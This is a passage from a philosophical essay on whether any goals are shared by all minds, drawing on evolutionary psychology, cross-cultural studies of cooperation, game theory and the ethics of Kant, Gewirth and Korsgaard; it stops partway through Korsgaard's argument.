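Local adaptations can spread quickly. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, by Kaj Sotala, discusses a book in which Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending dispute the view that human psychology has hardly changed in the past 50,000 years, though they accept that this was probably too short a time for new complex adaptations. The ability of adults to digest milk spread among peoples who kept dairy animals, and Tooby and Cosmides say that local conditions may likewise have favoured slightly different thresholds for anger. They report that about 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies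 within local groups, which counts against dividing humanity into distinct types but doesn't rule out small average differences in particular traits.

A deeper challenge comes from frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait becomes more advantageous as it becomes rarer. In a standard example, "hawks" fight over food and "doves" back down. Suppose the food is worth 2 units and an injury costs 4. Two hawks who meet are equally likely to win the food or get hurt, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. A hawk who meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets 0, while two doves share the food and get 1 each. If a fraction p of the population are hawks, then

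average for a hawk = −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p,

average for a dove = 1 − p.

Hawks and doves do equally well when each makes up half the population. If either type becomes more common than that, the other does better, so selection maintains both and never makes either universal.

Tooby and Cosmides accept that such strategies can coexist, but deny that each could depend on its own large set of genes, since recombination would scramble the sets. They think everyone would have to carry the genes for both strategies, with either a genetic switch or experience determining which one develops. They expect it to be experience in most cases, because a child who can tell whether aggression works where she lives will do better than one whose aggressiveness was fixed at conception.

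In *Adapting Minds* (2005), the philosopher David Buller argues that frequency-dependent selection could maintain different psychological adaptations within our species, and that evolutionary theory gives no general reason to expect all normal humans to share one psychology. Tooby and Cosmides have the better argument about complex sets of genes. But Buller's conclusion could still be right, because people who carry the same genes may still differ psychologically if a switch or an experience makes them develop differently. Male giant cuttlefish are a good example from another species. Some guard females, while others disguise themselves as females to get past the guards. We need evidence to determine whether humans have such types, because the argument from recombination can't settle it.

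### How people recognise a sibling

The disgust that most people feel at incest is a good example of an adaptation that affects both wants and moral judgements. Children of close relatives are more likely to be unhealthy, so ancestors who avoided incest had an advantage. They could not inspect a sibling's genes, however, and in *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides proposed that humans rely on two cues that used to be reliable. The first is seeing one's mother care for the sibling as a newborn. A younger child could not have seen this happen with an older sibling, but it can use the second cue, which is how long the two of them lived together.

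The researchers surveyed about 600 people on their siblings. They asked about favours and about donating a kidney to measure willingness to help a sibling. They also asked how disgusting participants found the idea of sex with the sibling, and how wrong they considered incest between other siblings. Among people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby, those who had lived with the sibling longer were more willing to help and more disgusted. People who had seen this care tended to be willing to help and strongly disgusted however long they had lived together. Whether people had seen this care and how long they had lived with the sibling also predicted how strongly they condemned incest between others.

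These are self-reports, and siblings who live together longer may become closer for many ordinary reasons. But that closeness would not explain why people who help a sibling more are also more repelled by the idea of sex with that sibling. An estimate of kinship that affects both motives explains this better.

The mechanism responds to its cues even when they mislead. Unrelated children who grow up together can come to feel like siblings, and people may be disgusted by incest even when the brother and sister can't have children. So this disgust, like the liking for sugar, is not a means to healthy offspring.

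If a clever species had ancestors who left the nest before they could meet a sibling, those ancestors would have had no use for a mechanism that prevents incest between siblings, and the species might see nothing wrong with incest. The human attitude therefore seems to be at least partly given by biology. Whether this origin discredits the moral belief is a separate question.

### Which motives people put first

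Psychologists have also tried to list the main human motives. In *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*, published in 2010, Douglas Kenrick and colleagues revised Abraham Maslow's famous pyramid, which placed bodily needs at the bottom and self-actualisation, the wish to realise one's potential, at the top. They replaced it with seven motives:

- immediate physiological needs
- self-protection
- affiliation
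- status and esteem
- finding a mate
- keeping a mate
- parenting

In "Renovating the Pyramid of Needs", Kenrick and colleagues removed self-actualisation as a separate level of Maslow's hierarchy because they thought much of it served status and, through status, mating. The levels in their version overlap, since a parent still needs food and safety.

This classification is based on evolutionary function, so it can misdescribe what people want. A painter may have inherited her drive from ancestors whose skill earned them status, yet want only to paint well, even if nobody sees the picture. Moving self-actualisation under status confuses her goal with the reason evolution produced it.

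In *Family Matters* (2020), Ahra Ko and colleagues studied which social motives matter most to people, using several kinds of data from more than 7,000 people in 27 societies. Participants generally rated caring for family and keeping a partner as most important, and finding a mate as much less important. Men, students and single people put more weight on finding a mate than others did, but even they rated caring for family higher. Psychologists taking an evolutionary approach had previously studied attraction and the choice of partners far more than family care.

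A larger dataset followed in 2022, when Cari Pick and colleagues published *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*. It covers 15,915 people, of whom 8,998 answered between 2016 and 2019 and 6,917 during the pandemic in 2020. The questions concern self-protection, avoiding disease, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and caring for kin. Nineteen countries took part in both waves, so researchers can check whether national differences persist when circumstances change. But they cannot track how any individual's motives changed, because each wave included different people.

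Neither dataset is a representative sample of humanity. In the first wave of the 2022 dataset, the average age was about 24, and women outnumbered men by more than three to two. A bias toward young people probably strengthens the main finding of Ko and colleagues' study, since young people might be expected to care most about finding a mate. A harder problem is that people may say family comes first because they think it should. Cultures also differ in whether they encourage strong or moderate answers on a rating scale, so comparing average scores between countries is risky.

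Ratings of importance are also weak evidence about priorities, which show in what a person would give up for what. A well-fed student may rate food as unimportant and still sell everything she owns to avoid starving. A questionnaire that covers each motive separately doesn't measure such tradeoffs. Surveys also can't discover motives that their designers left out. If a questionnaire is built around seven social motives, participants can't report that they care more about truth or justice.

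Even perfect data of this kind would not show that all minds share a motive. If caring for family were purely a local custom, we would expect to find societies without it, so finding it everywhere counts against that explanation. But we would find it in every human society whether all minds had it or only humans did. The argument from recombination also gives us reason to expect nearly all humans to share complex adaptations that no other species has. Evidence that all humans share a motive therefore usually supports assigning more of the human goal system to biology. Showing that more of it is common to all minds would require evidence from beyond humans.

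### Values shared with other mammals

In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), Sarma and Hay suggest that human values can be informally broken down into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. They wanted to give an artificial agent a rough first model of human values, which it could then improve by observing people.

For the first part they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who, with Lucy Biven, identified seven emotional systems common to mammals. His names for them are in capitals:

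- SEEKING drives exploration and helps the other systems to work, as when a mother searches for food for her young.
- RAGE directs an animal against a particular threat.
- FEAR first makes it freeze and may then make it flee.
- LUST leads to courtship and mating.
- CARE produces tenderness, especially towards offspring.
- PANIC/GRIEF causes the distress of separation and drives animals to seek company.
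- PLAY helps the young to form bonds and learn skills.

Panksepp places these systems mainly in regions beneath the neocortex, the large outer part of the human brain. Sarma and Hay treat the two levels as corresponding roughly to emotion and cognition. They suspect that many human conflicts come from different ways of satisfying the same underlying values. In their example, one friend wants Indian food for the spices and another wants Italian for the noodles, so both are happy with Thai.

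Other conflicts don't disappear in this way. Suppose two mothers each have a sick child and there is only enough medicine for one. Neither misunderstands the other, but the CARE system they share leads each to want *her own* child to get the medicine. Every mammal can therefore have a motive that refers to its own child, safety or status without any two of them preferring the same outcome.

The three parts are also hard to tell apart within one person. A man who is furious because a colleague insulted him in an email probably needs the RAGE system to feel fury, but he also needs enough intelligence to read the email and a culture in which its words are an insult. He would not be furious without all three, so the fury can't be divided into a fixed share for each. Tooby and Cosmides similarly argue that genes and environment interact to produce every trait, and that evolution determines which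 features of the environment an organism responds to.

The causal test works better here too. If the man had grown up elsewhere, he would probably still get angry, but at different things. This separates a general readiness for anger from the rule about what counts as an insult. Comparing mammals could then show which kinds of anger don't require human intelligence.

A motive found in every mammal is limited evidence about minds in general. Mammals inherited much of their brain from common ancestors, so finding the same motive in dogs, rats and humans may reflect only one evolutionary event. Mothers in all these species also feed their young on milk, a particular condition that favours maternal care. Evidence from lineages that became intelligent or social independently would be stronger. The queen bee who kills her daughters shows that social life alone doesn't guarantee the mammalian pattern.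 Sarma and Hay accept the orthogonality thesis and don't claim that mammalian motives are universal. They look to mammals because an arbitrary intelligent machine might share none of our values.

### Many values without a single utility function

Evolution may also have given humans something that no utility function describes. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Heylighen (2026) argues that organisms evaluate their options through many partly independent mechanisms. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, he calls them "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste can make an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it.

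Newer selectors build on older ones. Pain makes an animal pull away from a thorn, while imagination lets it avoid the bush before it feels anything. In humans, beliefs and social norms add further layers. Heylighen describes a kind of discussion in the brain among mechanisms that handle different problems, some in the next second and others in the next year. He says this system never combines its judgements into a single number.

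One of his reasons is that nobody could calculate a complete utility function. In chess, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, and ordinary life has no fixed list of moves. This shows that evolved agents don't choose by evaluating every possible future. But their choices could still fit a utility function that they never calculate, just as a precise equation describes a stone's fall although the stone calculates nothing.

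The independence of the selectors is a better reason, because independent mechanisms can produce choices that no utility function fits. Imagine an animal that can go to a berry patch, its herd or its burrow, and that goes wherever most of its selectors favour:

| Selector | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Patch | Herd | Burrow |
| Fear | Herd | Burrow | Patch |
| Tiredness | Burrow | Patch | Herd |

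Hunger and tiredness favour the patch over the herd, hunger and fear favour the herd over the burrow, and fear and tiredness favour the burrow over the patch. No utility function can represent the majority's preferences, because the patch would need a higher number than the herd, the herd a higher number than the burrow, and the burrow a higher number than the patch. Heylighen doesn't say that selectors vote, and a real brain may usually avoid such circles. But the example shows that an animal's preferences can be inconsistent even when each selector is consistent.

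If human choices sometimes work like this, there is no single function U to write as the sum of a shared part and a biological part. A defender of the division could still divide the selectors by asking which of them other species have. However, removing one selector can change which choices the others settle. Without tiredness, hunger and fear both still favor the herd over the burrow, but they conflict on the other two choices and leave them unsettled.

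Heylighen differs from Tooby and Cosmides in describing evolved values as "aimed at maximizing" fitness. He thinks that selection eliminates organisms whose selectors systematically mislead them. That may be true over many generations, but the taste for sugar has systematically misled people for as long as sweets have been cheap, and most people still have it. His account of selectors as stand-ins fits Tooby and Cosmides' view better, since the sense of taste responds to sweetness and bitterness whatever their current connection with survival.

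He uses the evolutionary account to argue that language models have no inherent values, since nobody selected them to survive and reproduce. They have only preferences they acquired through training, largely on human writing. If so, finding a human value in such a model would be poor evidence that minds in general share it, because the model could have learned it from us.

Heylighen also traces much of people's intuitive sense of fairness to biological instincts so old that nobody can fully explain them. If he is right, fairness seems to belong to the biological part of a mind's goals, though intelligent beings with very different ancestors could also share it if they needed rules for living together.

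## Rules of cooperation as a candidate for the shared part

Humans and bees are only distantly related, but both live in groups that have to share food, defend a home and get work out of their members. If such problems have only a few workable solutions, separate lineages might arrive at the same rules, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both have to swim fast. Rules such as "repay favours" would then be common to social agents of any origin, even though each species evolved them separately.

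As an argument about goals, the proposal needs four premises:

1. Agents who live together keep meeting the same problems of cooperation, whatever their origin.
2. Only a few kinds of rule solve these problems in a stable way.
3. Evolution, learning or reasoning leads the agents to those rules.
4. The agents come to value keeping the rules for its own sake.

If all four premises are true, social agents of any origin share some terminal goals. Without premise 4, they would share only instrumental ones. A shopkeeper who is honest only to keep his customers doesn't value honesty for its own sake, and he may cheat a tourist he will never see again.

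Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, suggests how premise 4 could come true. An agent may eventually come to value something for its own sake because it reliably leads to later rewards, a process he calls "intrinsification". But he adds that in humans, particular emotions and biases help this happen with morality, and that psychopaths may lack them. A clever species without those emotions might follow the rules of cooperation but never value them for their own sake.

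### When reciprocity pays

Suppose two farmers can help each other with the harvest. Helping costs the helper 1 and is worth 3 to the other. Each cell gives Ada's payoff and then Bea's:

| | Bea helps | Bea refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ada helps | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Ada refuses | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If they meet only once, Ada does better by refusing, no matter what Bea does, and the same is true for Bea. So both refuse and get 0, although both could have had 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

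Now suppose that after each harvest there is a probability w that they will face another one together. Bea plays "tit for tat", which means that she helps the first time and then copies whatever Ada did last. If Ada does the same, she can expect

2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2/(1 − w).

If Ada always refuses, she gets 3 at the first harvest and nothing afterwards. Reciprocity brings her at least as much when 2/(1 − w) ≥ 3, that is, when w is at least 1/3. She expects 20 from reciprocity if w = 0.9 but only 2.5 if w = 0.2, so in the second case she should refuse. If she cheats at every other harvest, she expects 3 − w over two harvests, because she must help once for nothing to regain Bea's help. Steady reciprocity brings 2 + 2w over the same two harvests, so this kind of cheating also does better only when w is below 1/3.

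A known end date has a more drastic effect. If both farmers know which harvest will be the last, neither has a selfish reason to help with it. Helping at the harvest before can't change what happens at the last one, so they have no selfish reason to help then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier harvest.

Reciprocity can also fail because one side is much stronger. Suppose Bea is a landlord with machinery, and Ada's help is worth only 0.5 to her. Trading favours then leaves Bea 0.5 worse off at every harvest. Or suppose Ada's help is worth 3 to Bea, but Bea can force her to work. Bea then gets 3 each time by giving nothing back, and only 2 by reciprocating. Expecting to remain neighbours for longer gives Bea no reason to help Ada in either case.

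Even between equals, the problem has more than one stable outcome. It is also stable for both farmers to always refuse, since neither gains by being the only one to help. Unequal bargains can be stable too. If Ada helps at every harvest and Bea at two out of three, Ada averages 1 per harvest and Bea about 2.3. Both do better than they would alone, so with a long enough future, each has a reason to keep to the bargain if the other would stop helping after a breach. Premise 2 is therefore true only in a loose sense, because the game favours *some* rule of reciprocity but doesn't determine how much each farmer gets.

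### Seven kinds of cooperation

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), by the anthropologists Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, is the most systematic attempt to find such rules among humans. Their theory, "morality as cooperation", is that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They use biology and game theory to derive seven kinds of morally good behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

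Bravery and respect are on this list because they come from contests, like the one between hawks and doves, that rivals can settle without fighting. If both rivals display their strength and the weaker one defers, they settle who gets the food and neither risks an injury.

Curry and colleagues tested the theory on ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living among a people. They took 60 societies from a sample designed to represent the world's regions and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three settled all their disagreements through discussion.

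They found 962 moral judgements, 961 of them favourable to the cooperative behaviour. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. According to seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

On average, Curry and colleagues found between four and five of the seven behaviours in each society's ethnographies. They found more in societies that anthropologists had written more about, so some of the missing behaviours probably went unrecorded.

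Alfano, Cheong and Curry later ran a larger study, *Moral universals* (2024). They compiled lists of words associated with each behaviour, such as "alliance" for group loyalty and "split the difference" for fairness, and used a computer to count these words in 9,653 paragraphs on the ethics of 256 societies, including the original 60. They then used the hand-coded paragraphs to estimate which word counts indicated that a value was present. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

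| Value | 60 societies, by hand | Same 60, by computer | All 256, by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Bravery (by computer, also generosity) | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Respect for superiors | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fair division | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The computer flagged too many paragraphs. It found 110 of the 138 that the human coders had marked for helping kin, but wrongly flagged 469 others. Alfano and colleagues admit that it also couldn't distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad". So the larger study is decent evidence that people in many more societies talk about these matters, but it adds little to the evidence that they approve of them, which still comes mainly from the 60 societies.

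Fair division has the weakest support of the seven rules, which counts against treating fairness as the obvious universal value. This is partly because Curry and colleagues counted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, and so left out much praise for sharing in general. Relieving suffering, another popular candidate, isn't on their list. They consider "care" too vague a term because it doesn't distinguish between helping a relative, an ally and a stranger.

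### Whether the method could have found anything else

An obvious objection is that researchers who code for cooperation will find it. The instructions to the coders strengthen this objection, because a mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as approval. The category of reciprocity also covered both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises, so a society that prizes vengeance and one that prizes forgiveness would both count as confirming the theory.

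In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that Curry and colleagues have to show that people moralise cooperation and nothing else, but people everywhere seem to have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead. He found it hardly plausible that anyone outraged by a man who has sex with a pig thinks the man is bad at cooperating. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, mentioned the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they said had contributed to starvation.

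In their reply, Curry and colleagues suggest that much of sexual morality may concern cooperation over mates and children, and that careless disposal of corpses endangers other people's health. Hindus may protect cows because they see them as family, as a mark of group identity or as animals they owe gratitude to. Some of these explanations may be right, but if a cow can count as kin, it is hard to think of a taboo the theory couldn't explain. Under the theory, people can also condemn a cooperative act when it interferes with some greater cooperation, so its defenders can answer most apparent counterexamples.

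The study's claim could have failed in one way, if some society had regarded bravery or loyalty to kin as generally bad. The coders would probably have noticed such a society, and they found none. This is strong evidence against the view that human moralities have nothing in common, but much weaker evidence that cooperation is the whole of morality.

### Differences in offers and in blame

Experiments show more variation than the ethnographies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other player accepts, they divide it that way. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

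The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran this game in 15 small-scale societies (*In Search of Homo Economicus*, 2001). Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, the average offer was about a quarter of the money, and people almost never refused. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered more than half on average. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues linked these refusals to a local custom by which accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on working with others outside the family.

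Societies also differ in how much a wrongdoer's intentions matter. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compared moral judgements in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. People in all ten gave some weight to intentions and circumstances, but those in the two Western societies gave them more (Medical Xpress, 2016). According to the paper's significance statement, intentions made no difference in some cases. Barrett and colleagues think the pattern familiar from industrialised societies may be a fairly recent cultural norm.

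A rule of reciprocity that returns harm for harm has to specify whether accidents count. Someone who breaks his neighbour's plough by mistake may be considered a free-rider under one version of the rule and an unlucky friend under another.

People may understand intentions and still disregard them. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes people in Madagascar who expect catastrophe to follow incest even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet the same people distinguish deliberate wrongs from accidental ones, and can do so even in the case of incest. Astuti and Bloch think they are considering both who is to blame and what such an act would mean for society.

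### Shared rules with local settings

Defenders of the proposal can reply that the rules are the same everywhere and only their settings are local. For instance, all peoples have some rule for dividing a joint gain, and local conditions determine the shares. This would explain Lamalera's generous offers, since a crew that hunts whales needs a reliable way to divide the catch. The reply is good when someone can predict the settings from the conditions. Curry and colleagues do predict that societies will prioritize the kinds of cooperation they most depend on, but neither of the two studies of ethnographies tested this. Henrich's findings on markets and joint work are some of the better evidence for this prediction.

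However, shared rules of cooperation often leave open what people care about most. Curry and colleagues found respect for property in 90 per cent of the societies they studied, but who could own what varied considerably, and in some places people could own each other. A slaveholder and an abolitionist can therefore both respect property while disagreeing about whether a particular woman should be free.

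Priorities among the rules also vary. Curry and colleagues couldn't measure this, but had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator on their study, gives an example from within a single tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while his later follower Xunzi wrote that a son should follow righteousness and not his father. Both valued family and justice but ranked them differently, so they would have wanted different outcomes in this case.

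The reply supports the claim that humans share a *form* of rule, but it supports a shared ranking of outcomes only in simple cases, where the rules don't conflict and everyone agrees on the settings. For example, most people everywhere would rather see a neighbour repay a favour than keep the benefit and give nothing back.

### Repugnant aliens

Evidence from humans can't show whether the rules extend to other minds, so philosophers and novelists have imagined such minds. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson imagine an intelligent species whose members think it morally right to practise cannibalism and incest, kill their parents and eat one another's faeces. Many animals do such things to survive. Ruse and Wilson conclude that each species' ethics is a product of its own genetic history, and that no moral principles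 exist outside the nature of particular species.

The example of aliens with revolting habits weakens the case for rules of cooperation less than the case for most other candidates. Such aliens might still keep promises and punish thieves. Termites eat one another's faeces partly to pass on the microbes that help them digest wood, so for an intelligent termite this could be an ordinary way of helping the group. Someone who believes in shared rules can say that the termite and the human follow the same rule but act differently because their bodies differ.

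Yudkowsky's science-fiction story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) contains a harder case. Its aliens have far more offspring than they can feed. Their ancestors survived because every parent gave up its young to the group's cull, and the group punished parents who withheld theirs. The species came to regard eating its children as the centre of morality. Adults eat the children even though they love them and the children are conscious and suffer.

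These aliens do well by the standards of morality as cooperation. Sparing one's own child is free-riding, since that child eats food that other parents gave up their children to save. Eating the child is fair, loyal and no doubt brave. Smith and Kurzban mention a milder parallel on Earth, in which burying beetles kill some of their larvae and feed them to the rest. The humans in the story still want to stop the aliens from eating their children, and the aliens think that humans should start eating theirs. Both species agree that nobody should cheat the group, but they have opposite preferences about the outcome that matters most to both.

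A story shows only that such a species is conceivable. Evolution might usually produce smaller litters instead. A species that acquired contraception could solve the original problem without killing anyone, but the aliens value the eating for its own sake, just as people with plenty of food still like sugar. Premise 4 was supposed to explain how useful rules become shared terminal goals, but in this case the terminal goal is one species' peculiar solution, and it persists long after the problem has gone.

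### Concern for others or a strategy towards equals

Agents may keep the rules of cooperation because they care about others, or because they want others to treat them well. These motives lead to different behaviour when the other person can't repay a favour or retaliate for an injury. If the powerful landlord cares about Ada, she will help with the harvest even though Ada can't repay her, but she won't if she cooperates only to be treated well in return.

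Much of the human evidence fits the idea that rules of cooperation are a strategy for dealing with people nearby. The coders' description of respect for property includes not stealing "from your group at least". In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues found that people tended to judge a harmful act less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. Distance affects how much the judge stands to gain by condemning the culprit, even though the victim's pain is the same.

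Societies that deal with a wider range of people may also extend their morality to more people. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that groups with more trade and money told more stories about trust and about moral values that apply to everyone. His evidence that markets caused the difference is only tentative.

Curry and colleagues describe morals as strategies for cooperation "as opposed to altruism", and expect them to be self-serving "ultimately, genetically". But sympathy, like the liking for sugar, need not aim at the benefit that led natural selection to favour it. Even if sympathy spread because sympathetic people made good partners, a nurse who feels it for a dying patient isn't hoping for a favour in return. Human morality can therefore include real concern for the weak.

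Other species needn't have acquired the same motive, however. The farmers' game rewards helping and punishes refusal whatever the players' motives, so one species might cooperate out of sympathy, another out of pride in keeping its word, and a third by working out the payoffs each time. Similarly, Bloom says that rats and dogs respond to cooperation, presumably without any notion of right and wrong. The argument from cooperation thus gives some reason to expect social agents who meet repeatedly as rough equals to reciprocate, but no reason to expect them all to be kind to those who have nothing to offer.

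### Bostrom's layers of norms

Bostrom's *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, a draft, describes how norms might hold far beyond one species without being part of every mind. In his account, the members of a group come to agree, openly or tacitly, on what they will punish, and powerful members have more say. The group's moral norms are the rules that describe how its members would praise and blame if they corrected their obvious errors of fact and logic. If people shun a man for a theft he didn't commit, for example, their shunning doesn't reflect a moral norm, because they wouldn't blame him if they knew he was innocent.

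Groups with their own norms can also contain one another. A family belongs to a profession or a town, which belongs to a civilisation. Bostrom conjectures that the outermost norms might be set by a "cosmic host", meaning whatever beings have the dominant influence on the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation or gods. These beings might coordinate because they meet, because they dislike one another's disapproval, or because each reasons that others in its position will decide as it does.

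Bostrom compares a small civilisation to a worker in a company. Only the junior manager can affect her directly, but the senior manager can affect the junior one, so she has reason to learn what the senior manager wants. In the same way, humans might have reason to respect norms from beyond their own society. Bostrom guesses that these norms would favour modesty, cooperation that benefits everyone involved, and not harming things that the host is likely to care about.

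This is a different kind of universality from the one the four premises describe. The worker may obey the senior manager's rules without sharing any of his goals. Likewise, every civilisation could be subject to a norm that most of them would drop if they dared. Bostrom allows that agents may come to value norms for their own sake, and even that humans may have a duty to do so, but the host's power doesn't guarantee that they will.

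His account also leaves the content of the outermost norms almost entirely open. He doesn't claim to know that a host exists or that its members agree. He imagines two communities, each with the norm that everybody should favour it. Clearer thinking might not lead them to agree, and he can only recommend that they work out a compromise. Agents with different final values could also reach a compromise by bargaining, but the result would depend on what each had to bargain with.

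Bostrom sees that this is a problem for the weak. Norms shaped by the powerful may still protect the weak, either because some of the powerful are compassionate or because a faction once needed popular support and gave protection in return. He thinks a future with some concern for the weak would be much better than one without it, and hopes that the higher norms require it, but he has no argument that they must. He says that one good reason to save a bumblebee that has strayed into the house is to make a cooperative move towards "the great unknown". A person who saves the bee for that reason hopes that something far more powerful will one day treat her the same way, and she need not care about the bee.

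## Requirements of reason as a candidate for the shared part

Rules of cooperation matter mainly to agents who need partners. Some philosophers have looked for a commitment that even a solitary, powerful mind would have, simply because it reasons and acts. If such a commitment exists, all rational agents share it, and they are a much larger class than evolved social species.

### Kant's universal law

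Kant made the division in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (also translated as *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*). He argued that inclinations such as hunger, ambition and sympathy belong to human nature, while the law that binds all rational beings comes from reason alone, so moral philosophy should borrow nothing from the study of human beings. He would not call a rule a moral law if it rested even partly on a human motive, however many people followed it. For him, a survey showing that all humans value family or reciprocity would therefore not be evidence about morality.

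A law that can't depend on what anyone happens to want can't prescribe any particular goal. Kant thought it could still require people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. He called the principle behind an action its maxim. In his example, a man needs money and knows that he can't repay a loan, but also that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay it. His maxim is to borrow money when he is short of it and promise to repay it, although he knows he never will.

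To test this maxim, Kant imagines a world in which everyone in need acts on it as if by a law of nature. Nobody there would believe such a promise, so nobody could get a loan by making one. The man would have to will both that his promise gets him the money and that promises like his get nobody any money. Kant objects that the man's plan works only because other people don't do what he is doing. One lie won't destroy people's trust, and Kant doesn't claim it will.

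Darwin's clever bee passes the test more easily. Her maxim is to kill her brothers when the hive no longer needs them. If every worker did the same, the hives would carry on and her plan would still succeed.

Kant also rejected maxims that could be universal laws but that nobody could will as laws. A prosperous man who never helps others can imagine a world where nobody helps anyone, but he can't will it, because he may need help one day. A being that never needed help could will such a world without conflict, so the duty to help seems to depend on the kind of fact about human nature that Kant wanted to exclude. The worker bee resembles that being, since she will never be a drone. A Kantian can reply that her brothers are rational beings too and that their ends must count for her, but that reply needs its own argument.

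Kant's law also differs in kind from a term in a utility function. The man's wish for money comes from inclination, and the law only forbids one way of getting it. Without any inclinations, he would have no plans to test against the law. So Kant could be right even if nobody can write human goals as a universal term plus a biological one.

### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from the bare fact that someone acts for a purpose. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, the agent reasons about itself:

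1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
2. I can't achieve them without freedom and well-being, so these are necessary goods for me.
3. I must have freedom and well-being.
4. Other people should not interfere with my having them, so I have a right to them.
5. I claim this right only because I am an agent with purposes, so all agents have it.

"Good" here means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standards, so a burglar regards his burglaries as good. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health, and whatever an agent needs to keep and improve its ability to act.

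Gewirth claims that every rational agent must *hold* that agents have these rights, not that he has proved they do. A defender of the division needs only the first claim. The commitment would also have a good deal of moral content. It covers anyone who can be expected to become an agent later, so Yudkowsky's aliens would contradict themselves by eating their children.

Up to step 3, however, the agent has spoken only about its own needs. Step 4 introduces a demand on others, which Gewirth supports in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* with a proof by contradiction. Suppose I deny that others ought to leave my freedom alone. Then they may take it away, so it is permissible for me not to have it, which contradicts my earlier claim that I must have it.

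A clever hare chased by a fox must escape if it is to do anything else with its life. The hare can recognize this and still think that the fox, which also has to eat, is doing nothing wrong. These thoughts don't conflict, because only the first is about what the hare's purposes require.

Gewirth insists that both words express the agent's own requirements. That restores the contradiction, but now step 4 means only that the hare's purposes require the fox to leave it alone. The fox can accept that and keep chasing the hare. Step 5 extends the claim to all agents, so it means only that every agent's purposes require others to leave it alone. The hare and the fox can both believe this without either having a reason to change its behaviour. So step 4 either doesn't follow from step 3 or is too weak to support a moral conclusion.

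The philosopher Martin Golding raised the related objection that a prudent agent with no interest in morality would neither assert nor deny that it had rights, because it wouldn't use the word. Gewirth accepted that this would be conclusive if such an agent could do without every notion of "ought", but he argued that it can't. If only one action will save its life, the agent must accept that it ought to take that action. It must then accept that it ought to be free to do so, and therefore that others ought not to stop it. The hare can accept that it ought to run, but the reply then moves from what the hare ought to do to what the fox ought to do, which is the move that Golding questioned.

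Gewirth also pointed out that slaves have claimed a right to freedom even though their masters recognised no such right. This shows that people can claim rights without prior agreement. But the slaves were surely saying that slavery wronged them, not just that it got in the way of their plans.

A later defence, *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, argues that prudence requires agents to identify with the role of a "generic agent". Someone who saw herself mainly as one agent among many might well take other agents' claims as seriously as her own. But the hare can know that it needs what every agent needs, and plan accordingly, while caring about itself only as this particular hare.

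### Korsgaard's argument from identity to humanity

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard offers the closest counterpart in philosophy to the division between universal and biological goals. She starts from people's ability to question their own motives. In one of her examples, a lawyer finds that a dead client made a new will, leaving his money to a worthless nephew instead of to medical research. The lawyer could secretly destroy the new will. She would disapprove of herself, but she believes that people disapprove of such acts because they usually do harm, and this one would do good. So she is inclined to ignore her disapproval and do what is useful. Korsgaard replies that the lawyer could keep questioning and ask why usefulness is a reason to do anything.

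Korsgaard's answer to this regress runs roughly as follows:

1. A reflective agent can step back from any desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. While she reflects, she can't act on it unless she decides that it is.
2. To decide, she needs a principle, which she gets from a "practical identity", a description under which she values herself. A psychiatrist, for example, keeps her patients' secrets because that is part of being a psychiatrist.
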